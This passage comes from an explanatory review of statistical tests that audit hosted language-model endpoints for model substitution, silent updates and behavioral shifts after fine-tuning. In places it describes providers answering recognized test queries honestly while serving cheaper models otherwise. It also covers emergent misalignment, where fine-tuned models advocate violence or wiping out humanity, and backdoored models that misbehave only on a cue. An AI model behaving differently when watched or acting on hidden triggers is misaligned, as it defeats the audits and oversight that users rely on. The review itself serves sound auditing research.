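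Stored counts for other models can help. For each candidate s, the auditor computes how likely the relay's answers would be if it sent a share ρ of requests to that candidate and the rest to the claimed model:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{mix}}(z)=(1-\rho)\,\theta_{\mathrm{claimed}}(z)+\rho\,\theta_s(z),$$

where θ(z) is a model's probability of giving answer z. The best-fitting s and ρ estimate the substitute and its share. In simulations of full substitution, this identified the right model 98% of the time with five answers per question. With an even mix and 50 answers per question, the typical error in the estimated share was about 6 percentage points. The simulations always included the true substitute among the candidates, and a real auditor may not have its counts.

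Evidence from live services agrees with the 2024 audit. In August 2026, *Ventor-QTest* (2026) compared seven routes on 12 fixed contexts, using counts of the text each returned. The official route passed its self-check (p = 0.515), but all six third-party routes failed. The paper limits this conclusion to those contexts, settings and dates, and it doesn't show that the third parties used different weights.

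### Who can use each test

The reference sample determines who can run a test and what it can show.

| Test | Requests to the endpoint | Reference | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | About 250, ten per prompt | Any trusted sample of answers | Open models, or any model over time |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100, one per prompt | A local copy with token probabilities | Open models |
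| LINEUP | One per audited reply | Several new replies from the official endpoint | Relays of open or closed models |
| Finite-choice relay test | 250, 50 per question | Stored counts from a trusted endpoint | Relays of open or closed models |

A customer can check whether a closed model has changed since last month by using Model Equality Testing with last month's answers as the reference sample. The relay test could work the same way if the customer collected the counts before the change. The customer can't collect a reference sample after the change, so it is worth saving one as soon as an application works well. The rank-based test doesn't fit this situation because, as *DiFR* (2025) notes, it needs the reference model's own probabilities.

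### When a provider tries to hide the change

All these tests assume that the audited answers are typical of what other users get. A provider who recognizes test queries can answer them with the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everyone else. No statistic computed from the audited answers can reveal this. Ordinary prompts sent once each are harder to recognize than repeated questions or public benchmarks. Even so, Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a provider who knows exactly how it works.

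A provider can also mix models without recognizing which prompts are tests. If a share s of answers comes from a substitute, the difference between the endpoint's distribution and the reference is s times what it would be under full substitution, and the squared MMD is s² times as large. At s = 0.2, the test needs about 25 times as much data.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared several kinds of evidence under such conditions. They trained classifiers on 10,000 texts per model version to tell quantized models from the originals. Accuracy stayed between about 49% and 52%, no better than guessing, although similar classifiers reach about 98% on texts from different models. Asking a model for its name didn't help either, because the answers gave at most its family and developer, and a hidden instruction could usually change them. Model Equality Testing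 had less than 20% power on the smaller quantized models they tried, which fits Gao and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B.

Cai and colleagues conclude that text alone is weak evidence against subtle or adaptive substitution. They consider log probabilities stronger evidence, but a provider can withhold them. Their strongest option is a trusted execution environment, secure hardware that can certify which software and model it is running. This would verify the model directly rather than infer its identity from its answers, but only if the provider adopts the hardware.

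## Can single tokens or log probabilities reveal a change more cheaply?

Each sampled word is a single draw from the model's probabilities, so estimating those probabilities from text takes many samples. Suppose the chance that a model opens its answer with "Hello" falls from 60% to 56%. An auditor who counts opening words needs about 2,400 answers from before the change and as many from after it to detect the fall with 80% power. An endpoint that returns log probabilities gives both percentages directly. A few requests could then be enough if the values stayed fixed for an unchanged model, but in practice they vary slightly between requests.

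### Why identical requests give different values

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A language model computes many long sums for every token. The server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for small and large batches. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason identical requests give different results. The calculation is repeatable for a given batch, but the batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't see or control. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number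 or version of the graphics processors can also significantly change a model's answers.

These tiny rounding differences can change the text. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. When the researchers switched to software that adds in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same fix for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Until hosted endpoints adopt it, an auditor has to treat each log probability as a noisy measurement.

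### Log probability tracking

Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks. The log probability of each possible first token fluctuated around a steady average. Their method, log probability tracking, compares these averages:

1. It sends the same short prompt N times in each period and asks for one token of output with its log probabilities.
2. It lists every token that appears in any reply. Endpoints return only the likeliest tokens, so some tokens are missing from some replies. The method gives a missing token the lowest value in that reply, since its true value can't be higher.
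3. It averages each token's log probability over the reference replies (ā′ᵢ) and over the current replies (āᵢ).
4. It computes the mean absolute difference over all m tokens:

$$S=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\left|\bar a_i-\bar a'_i\right|.$$

5. It shuffles whole replies between the two periods to get a p-value, as in any permutation test.

Suppose "Hello" falls from 60% to 56%, "Hi" rises from 30% to 34%, and "The" stays at 5%. Their log probabilities change by 0.069, 0.125 and 0, so S is 0.065. If a token's log probability varies across identical requests with a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between two ten-request averages has a standard error of about 0.009. The shift in "Hello" alone is nearly eight times that, so ten requests per period are more than enough to detect it.

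The statistic compares only averages, so it would miss a change that made the values noisier without changing their averages, such as a move to a more varied pool of machines.

### Tiny changes in the laboratory

To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that produces 58 altered versions of a given model. Some versions are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps on single conversations. Others have random noise added to their weights, or have a fraction of their weights removed, from 1 in 1,024 up to all. The conversations came from real users of GPT-4, which makes the fine-tuning hard to detect because the models already produce similar text.

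The researchers applied TinyChange to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They mixed their test prompts with random user traffic to create realistic batch noise, and gave each method ten replies per prompt in each sample. They compared log probability tracking with Model Equality Testing and with a test of accuracy on 100 algebra questions.

| Method | ROC AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
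|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one request per prompt each hour. Running a full test every hour, with ten new replies per prompt, would cost ten times as much, or about $1.40 a year for log probability tracking and $1,460 for Model Equality Testing. At either rate, log probability tracking is about 1,000 times cheaper.

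The intervals for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the overall AUCs are weak evidence that either is more accurate. The difference is clearer for small changes. Log probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when a model had lost 1 in 1,024 of its weights, the smallest loss in the benchmark. To reach the same AUC, the algebra questions needed a loss of 1 in 16, and Model Equality Testing needed a loss of half. Log probability tracking also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. The choice of prompt hardly mattered, as the longest, at 33 tokens, improved the AUC by only about 0.01 over the letter "x".

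All three methods had trouble with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the update. They measured how far each kind of training moved the smallest model's weights.

| Training steps | Distance moved, LoRA | Distance moved, ordinary fine-tuning |
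|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000043 | 0.000013 |
| 16 | 0.000000095 | 0.00013 |
| 256 | 0.000014 | 0.0035 |

By this measure, 256 steps of LoRA changed the model about as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute this to LoRA being able to move the weights in far fewer directions, so it can make only part of the full update. The learning rate probably matters too. They used the same very low rate for both methods, but developers usually choose a higher one for LoRA, so real LoRA updates may be easier to detect.

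### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues also ran the method on live services. They queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour, for a combined 42.8 years of observation.

The researchers didn't use the permutation test to decide when to report a change, because daily cycles in server load make it unreliable on live services. In the "Hello" example, if a busier server shifted an average by 0.05, ten afternoon replies would differ from ten nighttime replies by more than five standard errors. The live rule therefore compared each 24-hour period with the one before, so that both covered a full daily cycle. It reported a change if the score S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the mean of the last 100 hourly scores.

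Twelve standard deviations is weaker evidence than it sounds because the scores overlap heavily. Each one uses 48 hours of data and shares 47 of them with the next. A hundred scores therefore span only 147 hours, or about three separate 48-hour stretches, which makes the estimate of the standard deviation unreliable. The requirement that S exceed 1.0 is a better safeguard. It requires the probability of a typical listed token to rise or fall by a factor of about 2.7, so the live run did not flag most of the small changes that the method can detect in the laboratory.

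The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two of these changes were duplicates, because the free and paid versions of the same model changed together. OpenAI, xAI and Azure combined had 3 suspected changes in 11.3 years of observation, while the other seven providers, which mostly host open models, had 34 in 31.5 years. All of OpenAI's 19 endpoints were stable.

Nobody outside the companies knows which of the 37 were real changes to a model. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In one case the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the provider had only altered how it converts tokens to text. Without a list of true changes, we can't calculate the rule's false alarm rate or how many changes it missed.

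Log probability tracking also depends on what providers allow. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, though not on its own service. At the prices above, this minimum makes each request about twelve times as expensive.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed black-box border input tracking (B3IT), a method for endpoints that return only text. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token of the output.

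Before a model picks a token, it gives each one a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature T. If two tokens' scores differ by g, the odds between them are therefore e^(g/T). Two tied tokens each come up half the time at any temperature. If a small update then moves one of them ahead by 0.01, the split at a temperature of 1 becomes 50.25% to 49.75%, which is almost impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds become e¹⁰, and the leading token comes up more than 99.99% of the time.

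Chauvin and colleagues make this precise with a signal-to-noise ratio. Let p be the model's distribution over first tokens, let v_i be the rate at which the score of token i changes as the weights move in the direction of the update, and let ε be the size of the update. Their formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{i\sim p}(v_i)}{T^2}.$$

The numerator is the variance of v_i over tokens drawn from p. If one token gets nearly all the probability, there is hardly any variation, and a change is hard to detect. With n samples and a 5% false alarm rate, the best possible test misses a small change with probability

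$$\Phi\!\left(1.645-\varepsilon\sqrt n\,\mathrm{SNR}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It reaches 80% power when n is about 6.2/(ε² SNR²).

As the temperature T falls toward zero, the ratio falls to zero if a single token is most likely, because the variance shrinks exponentially, much faster than T². If two tokens tie for most likely, the variance approaches (v₁ − v₂)²/4 while T² keeps shrinking, so the ratio grows without limit. The exception is an update that moves the tied tokens by exactly the same amount, which has probability zero for a random update.

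The table gives the number of samples needed for 80% power when an update changes the gap between two tokens' scores by 0.01. The calculation leaves out all other tokens and assumes that the auditor knows the reference distribution exactly.

| Temperature | Samples if the tokens tie | Samples if one leads by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 | 310,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 14 million |
| 0.01 | 25 | about 10⁴⁴ |

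Chauvin and colleagues find many exact ties, even though scores can take so many values that ties should almost never happen. They attribute the ties to low precision, which rounds nearby scores to the same value, and to batch noise, which puts one token ahead on some requests and the other on the rest. This noise complicates log probability tracking, but it helps B3IT. However, it also means that the split on a border input can depend on how busy the server is, as well as on the model.

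### From ties to a test

To find border inputs, the auditor sends each short prompt, usually a single token, three times at temperature 0 and keeps the prompts that produce more than one first token. If two first tokens are equally likely, both will appear within three tries 75% of the time. The auditor then sends each border input 50 times to build a reference sample.

The simplest test is the support test, which compares only the sets of tokens that appear. It reports a change if any token appears in one sample but not in the other. If k tokens are equally likely and nothing has changed, the false alarm rate with n′ reference samples and n current ones is at most

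$$k\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)^{n'}+k\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)^{n}.$$

With k = 2, 50 reference samples and 3 current ones, the false alarm rate is 2/2⁵⁰ + 2/2³, or about 25%. Almost all of this comes from the current samples, because three fair coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. Six current samples would lower the rate to about 3%. Using five border inputs with three samples each, and reporting a change if any of them fails, would raise it from 25% to 76%.

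In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead compute the total variation distance for each border input and average it over five of them. For two tokens, this distance is the change in one token's share. Three current samples give a share of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the reference share is 1/2, the distance is therefore 1/2 when all three samples agree and 1/6 otherwise. If an update breaks all five ties, the average is 1/2. An unchanged model reaches 1/2 only if all five inputs each give three identical tokens, with probability (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. An alarm that requires three identical tokens from at least four of the five inputs would have a false alarm rate of only 1.6%.

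At GPT-4.1's prices, these 15 requests an hour cost $2.20 a year. On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at that price, slightly below log probability tracking. The best text-only alternative at the same price, Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, reached 0.61, rising to 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. Five prompts with ten samples each worked better than one prompt with 50.

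### Border inputs on live services

Chauvin and colleagues looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints. They found at least one on 73% of them after trying 1,000 prompts on each, and on 76% after 2,000. The figure rose to 78% when they included models that answer only after some reasoning, which costs more per request.

A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another, so the auditor has to search again for each model and probably after each change. But in the live run below, finding and sampling the border inputs cost less than half a cent per endpoint.

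As the temperature falls toward zero, the number of requests needed to find a border input approaches a limit, but at exactly zero the number differs from that limit for many endpoints, for reasons that remain unexplained. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, suspects special rules for temperature 0 but doesn't see why they would cause such a jump. An auditor should use the same temperature for the reference and current samples.

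In the live run, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They reported a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. This pattern would almost never occur by chance, but the rule can't detect a problem that lasts only a day or two.

Eight endpoints met the condition. The public changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirms one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters. Two of the other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had replaced the same model a few days earlier, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest a link, but this is speculative because these are different companies.

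### Stability Monitor

A third system, Stability Monitor, uses the same prompts for every endpoint, so it doesn't need to search for new ones after a change. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe how it works:

1. It sends a fixed set of prompts several times each, 800 requests in all, and keeps the first token of each answer. It converts each token to a vector with a fixed embedding. The result is one fingerprint.
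2. It computes the energy distance between the new fingerprint and a baseline for each prompt, then adds up the distances.
3. It gets a p-value by shuffling the vectors within each prompt.
4. It combines the p-values over time using e-values, and reports a change when the total evidence passes a threshold.
5. It then makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

Leshin and colleagues chose energy distance over the closely related MMD because energy distance has no settings to tune. The embedding also affects what the monitor detects, because energy distance gives less weight to a switch between tokens with similar vectors. The total variation distance in B3IT treats any two different tokens as equally far apart.

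The researchers tested the monitor by running it every hour on a model they hosted themselves and changing one thing at a time. At the next fingerprint, it detected a switch from Qwen to Llama, an upgrade from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, a change of serving software, and quantization from 16 to 8 bits. It needed 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which changes the output only slightly. If two candidates for the first token have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, the likelier one comes up 64.1% of the time at 0.7 and 66.3% at 0.6. The monitor can detect such a small shift only because it adds up evidence over time.

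The monitor raised no false alarms in these tests, but the tests were short. The monitor also compares every fingerprint with the same baseline and replaces that baseline automatically after an alarm, two weaknesses described earlier.

An 800-request fingerprint uses about 53 times as many requests as one B3IT check. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly fingerprints would cost $84 a year for output alone, even with a single output token per request. The monitor usually runs every few hours instead.

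In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues compared live endpoints for the open model Kimi K2 from several providers. The endpoint run by Moonshot, which made the model, was stable throughout. Nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm. The researchers don't give a cause, but spreading requests over a changing mix of machines would be expected to produce constant alarms. In that case, recording the alarms as separate changes would be misleading, because the endpoint never had a stable state to change from.

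In December 2025, the monitor flagged an endpoint at another provider, Parasail. The company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

### What a first token can't show

Some changes do not affect the first token. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop. They consider such cases rare because most updates change weights throughout the model, and those weights also determine the first token. Their laboratory results support this for fine-tuning, pruning and noise.

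The argument is weaker for changes outside the model. A filter that replaces some finished answers with a refusal does not change the reply to "x", and neither does a router that sends only long programming questions to a cheaper model. Log probability tracking can also miss a change in temperature, since an endpoint may calculate the log probabilities before applying the temperature.

Small differences can also appear late in an answer. In the Feynman experiment, all 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A test that recorded only the first token of each answer would have found no variation, although a test of the log probabilities might have found some.

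Models that reason before they answer are also harder to test this way, because the first visible token follows a long text that varies from run to run and so isn't sampled directly from the model's probabilities for the prompt. B3IT uses the first word of the reasoning if the endpoint returns it, but two Amazon Bedrock endpoints didn't return the reasoning, so the method couldn't run on them. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) excluded some flagship chat endpoints that billed 40 to 60 tokens for a one-word answer but returned no reasoning.

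### Harmless changes that set off the alarm

The alarm about Parasail was statistically correct, but a customer who wanted to know whether Parasail had replaced the model would call it a false alarm. The more sensitive a test is, the more often this will happen. A method that can detect one step of fine-tuning can probably also detect a new type of graphics processor, and its score does not distinguish the two.

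Bruckner measured how much providers of the same model differ by collecting one-word answers, such as a random number or a favorite color, from 165 models on OpenRouter in four languages. The answer counts were compared using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1 here.

| What the study compared | Median divergence |
|---|---|
| Two halves of one model's answers | 0.140 |
| The same model at two providers | 0.227 |
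| Two different models | 0.463 |

The middle row matters most to an auditor because a threshold just above 0.140 would flag most pairs of providers, including many that serve the right model. A threshold high enough to accept those pairs would also accept a substitute that closely resembles the original.

In 10 of 34 comparisons, the same model served by two providers differed more than the closest 5% of pairs of different models did. The largest divergence was 0.716, for a small Llama model served by Cloudflare and Parasail. Even GPT-4 had a divergence of 0.392 between OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure. Bruckner doesn't accuse any provider of fraud and lists innocent explanations, including updated weights, developer-approved quantization, and caching.

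Choosing a measurement that harmless changes don't affect can reduce unwanted alarms. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents an audit that distinguishes nearby temperatures no better than chance. Its designers consider this a strength because a provider may adjust the temperature for legitimate reasons. The same audit can still detect quantization with the right prompt. When a small Qwen3 model ran at 4 bits instead of 16, 42% of its answers to a prompt with varied answers revealed the change. On a prompt with predictable answers, only 6% did, close to the 5% expected by chance. With the better prompt, about 72 requests are enough to catch a provider that sends a tenth of its traffic to the 4-bit version.

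Another way is to include harmless variation when setting the threshold. *API-TAIL* (October 2026) does this because honest providers run the same model in many different ways. It scores each answer by how atypical it is of a local copy of the claimed model, and counts the answers that remain atypical at every temperature considered. It then compares that count with counts from the genuine model under many legitimate settings. On 26 honest endpoints, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, the test had a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 cases in which a provider sent 10% of requests to a substitute model.

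*API-TAIL* needs a local copy of the model, so it can't check a closed one. A customer of a closed model can apply the same idea by collecting the reference sample over several weeks, at different times of day, so that it includes ordinary changes in load and hardware, though this makes small updates harder to detect. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their cheap test to decide when to run a more thorough one. For example, a customer could send "x" every hour and rerun a few hundred questions from their own application only after an alarm. The answers would show whether an update had broken the application, and an alarm caused by a hardware switch would lead to only one extra round of questions.

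## Can a test tell a harmful shift after fine-tuning from a harmless one?

A test of exact equality can't tell a harmful shift from a harmless one, because its null hypothesis is that nothing has changed. Fine-tuning nearly always moves a model's output probabilities a little, so with enough data the test will flag almost any update, good or bad. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) show that even a small change to a prompt can shift a model's answers. They asked a Llama 3 model whether the statistician Ronald Fisher was great, and it said "Yes" 87% of the time when the prompt called him "RA Fisher" and 95% of the time when it called him "R.A. Fisher". (One version of the second prompt also asked whether he was "a great man", so the dots may not explain the whole gap.) They collected 168,700 answers to each prompt, but about 210 per prompt would be enough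 to detect a gap that large with 80% power.

Acharyya and colleagues call such a result statistically significant but not operationally significant. An auditor can reduce these unwanted alarms by scoring each answer for a behavior that matters, such as toxicity, and comparing the scores instead of the texts. The auditor can also set a tolerance for how far the scores may shift before the test raises an alarm.

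### Betting on a behavior score

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, combine the two ideas. They call the problem behavioral shift auditing. Their test needs a behavior score, a function that gives every answer a number between 0 and 1. For toxicity they use Perspective API, a tool that estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic. The test then works as follows:

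1. It sends the same prompt to the reference model and the current model and scores both answers. Call the current score b and the reference score b′.
2. A small neural network φ, trained on all earlier batches, converts each score to a number between −q and q, where q is less than ½. The number is high for scores that the network expects to see more often from the current model.
3. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by

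$$S=\frac{1+\varphi(b)-\varphi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}},$$

where ε is the tolerance.

4. If wealth reaches 20, the test reports a change.
5. Otherwise it retrains φ on all the scores so far and continues with new prompts.

The tolerance applies to what Richter and colleagues call the neural net distance, the largest gap that any allowed network can produce between its average outputs on the two sets of scores:

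$$D=\sup_{\varphi}\big(\mathbb{E}\,\varphi(b)-\mathbb{E}\,\varphi(b')\big).$$

If D is at most ε, the expected payoff is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. The bet is then fair, so the false alarm rate is at most 5%, as in the betting tests described earlier.

For a behavior that is either present or absent, D is 2q times the change in its rate. Suppose the share of toxic answers rises from 5% to 20% and q is just under ½, so D is just under 0.15. If the two models' answers are independent, 19% of pairs have a toxic answer from the current model only, and 4% have one from the reference model only. The bet that grows wealth fastest multiplies it by 1.65 for the first kind of pair and by 0.35 for the second. Log wealth then grows by an average of 0.053 minus ε per pair.

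| Tolerance ε | Pairs needed to reach a wealth of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 56 |
| 0.02 | about 90 |
| 0.05 | about 950 |
| 0.06 or more | wealth shrinks on average |

The test therefore loses its power long before ε reaches the actual distance of 0.15. Richter and colleagues state in an appendix that a profitable bet exists whenever the distance exceeds ε, but this example contradicts that. The false alarm guarantee still holds, but the test will likely miss some shifts well above the tolerance.

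### Detecting a loss of safety training

Richter and colleagues first ran the test with no tolerance. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on 50,000 unsafe answers to remove their safety training, and saved ten checkpoints of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original nearly 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts for checkpoints farther from the original.

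When both sets of answers came from the same original model, the betting test raised false alarms in less than 5% of runs. The researchers also repeated a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch. Its false alarm rate was 8.3% on two of the three models, compared with 4.2% and 0% for the betting test. But each rate comes from 24 runs, so the tests differ by only one or two false alarms on each of these models, and the theory is a better reason to prefer the betting test than this experiment.

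### Allowing some variation

In a more realistic experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as translation and mathematics. This raised average toxicity, although none of the training was meant to do so. The model that changed most was trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. It ended up farther from the original than a model deliberately tuned to refuse fewer requests.

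The smallest tolerance they tried was 0.0038, their estimate of how far toxicity scores move when the original Llama 3 runs with different sampling settings. The largest was 0.076, the distance to the model tuned to refuse less. At low tolerances, the test flagged all five models in every run. Detection fell as the tolerance approached each model's estimated distance. The test still flagged one model in 3 of 24 runs at two tolerances above that model's estimated distance. A test with a true false alarm rate of 5% would give at least 3 false alarms in 24 runs about 12% of the time, so this is little cause for concern.

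For translation, they set the tolerance at 0.0072, the distance that Llama 3 8B moves when its prompt includes a few worked examples. They then compared Llama with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model. The test found a difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. Aya's translations were much better. Their average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, was 0.297, compared with 0.168 for Llama's.

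The alarm was correct, but the change it detected was an improvement. The test's bet can gain from any change in the scores, so the operator has to check whether they rose or fell. An operator who cares only about rising toxicity could restrict the test to networks whose output increases with the toxicity score. The bet would still be fair, and it would gain nothing from a fall in toxicity.

Setting the tolerance the same way gave a very different result for larger models. Worked examples raised the score of Llama 3 70B from 0.079 to 0.121, which put the tolerance at 0.0604. Aya-23-35B scored 0.123, and the test never flagged it in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. The test would probably not have flagged a harmful change of the same size either.

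### Side effects that nobody thought to score

A toxicity test can't detect a model that politely gives dangerous financial advice. This matters because fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behavior far outside that task, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that made the effect known, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity.

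A harmful shift may be hard to predict from the wording of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the misalignment largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented nearly the same code as material for a security course. Training data on other subjects can also cause misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%.

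Most studies of the effect use a single score, often the share of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions. Domingues and colleagues checked what that score misses. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, making 104 combinations, and measured eight behaviors on prompts outside each training subject. For each behavior, they divided the rise in its rate by the largest rise possible:

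$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}}{1-r_{\text{old}}}.$$

Averaged over the models, training on insecure code left the eight-question score at zero but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Training on a set of misaligned mathematics answers also left the score at zero but shifted deception by 0.31. If a model's deception rate starts at 60%, a shift of 0.31 raises it to 72%.

The single score followed the average size of the changes well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but it was a poor guide to which behaviors had changed. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, and in 68% of them at least one behavior differed by more than 0.20. Each combination had only one training run, and language models judged the answers, so the individual figures are uncertain. Even so, the typical largest difference within a pair was four times what resampling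 the questions would produce.

Eight scores are clearly better than one, but they can still miss a harmful shift. Domingues and colleagues don't present their list as complete, and they cite work on models that pass standard evaluations and misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain cue. If the test prompts never include the cue, adding more scores won't reveal the misbehavior. Richter and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a specific input sets off.

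### Searching for side effects

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, look for changes in behavior without choosing the behaviors in advance. Their program groups prompts by topic and collects answers from the old and new models. For each group, one language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes a difference between them. A second model then reads new answers, without being told which model wrote them, and scores how well each fits the description. If the scores distinguish the old model's answers from the new model's, the program counts the difference as real. It also controls the false discovery rate, so on average no more than about 5% of the differences it reports should be false.

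Pope and colleagues tested the method by giving a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, at least one of the reported differences identified the persona.

They then used the program on a version of Llama 3 8B after ten small edits to its stored facts. A standard benchmark of yes-or-no questions showed almost no change, but the program confirmed about 41 of 135 proposed differences on one set of prompts and 37 of 50 on another. The edited model often strayed into talking about Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and one of the edits had involved Albania's capital, Tirana. The model was also more willing to justify harm or deception.

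The choice of prompts still matters. Pope and colleagues examined a version of Llama 2 whose developers had tried to make it forget Harry Potter. The program confirmed no differences on prompts about personality and values. It confirmed about ten out of 50 on prompts that asked the model to complete factual texts, where the altered model was vaguer and less accurate. The search cost about $0.09 per proposed difference, so an operator could run one after each major update and then add a score for any worrying behavior it finds.

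### When the scorer changes

A change in the scoring software can look like a change in the model. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* gives an extreme example, in which using a different rule to extract the final answers from the same outputs raised a model's measured accuracy on math problems from 23.2% to 56.6%.

Richter and colleagues' test avoids this problem while both models are available, because the same scorer grades both answers to each prompt. If a provider has retired the old model, the auditor needs its stored answers and not just their scores, since a later version of the scorer may grade more strictly. The auditor can then rescore both samples with the same version.

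Random errors in the scores are less serious than consistent ones. When Richter and colleagues added random noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually detected changes at the same rate. If a scorer consistently misses one kind of harm, more data won't help the test detect a change in that harm.

### How large is the shift?

A p-value depends on both the size of a shift and the amount of data, so an operator also needs an effect size, which measures the shift itself. In September 2025 and again a year later, *Auditing a Moving Target* asked the same dated version of GPT-4.1 how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. The change in the pattern of bias was statistically significant. Measured by effect size, founders from elite universities still received more money, but their advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of its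 earlier size. A further run five weeks later provides a baseline for ordinary variation.

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) report an effect size for free text alongside each p-value. They collect answers before and after a change, such as a new instruction or a different model, and convert them to embeddings. They then compute the similarities among the original answers and between the original and new answers. The effect size ω is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two sets of similarities. They obtain the p-value by shuffling the answers.

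In one experiment, GPT-4 was asked a medical question and told to play various roles. "Comedian" gave an ω of 0.32, which was significant, while "doctor" gave 0.22, which was not. Two finite sets of similarities always differ somewhat, so an ω of 0.22 can be noise. Subtracting the average ω for shuffled answers from the measured ω would make the result easier to interpret.

The results also show the limits of a general measure of meaning. Rauba and colleagues changed details of a patient's record that should affect medical advice, such as cholesterol, and details that shouldn't, such as the patient's name. Their poster reports close to chance ROC AUCs of 0.65, 0.56 and 0.43 for telling the two kinds of change apart with three different models. The cholesterol figures may not have affected the models' answers, or the test may have had too little power. Low power could also explain why the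 test found no significant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019. For medical advice, a score for the recommended treatment would probably work better than overall similarity.

### Three possible verdicts

Suppose an operator decides that the refusal rate can acceptably rise or fall by up to 2 percentage points. A confidence interval for the shift can then show whether it is within that limit, as well as whether it differs from zero.

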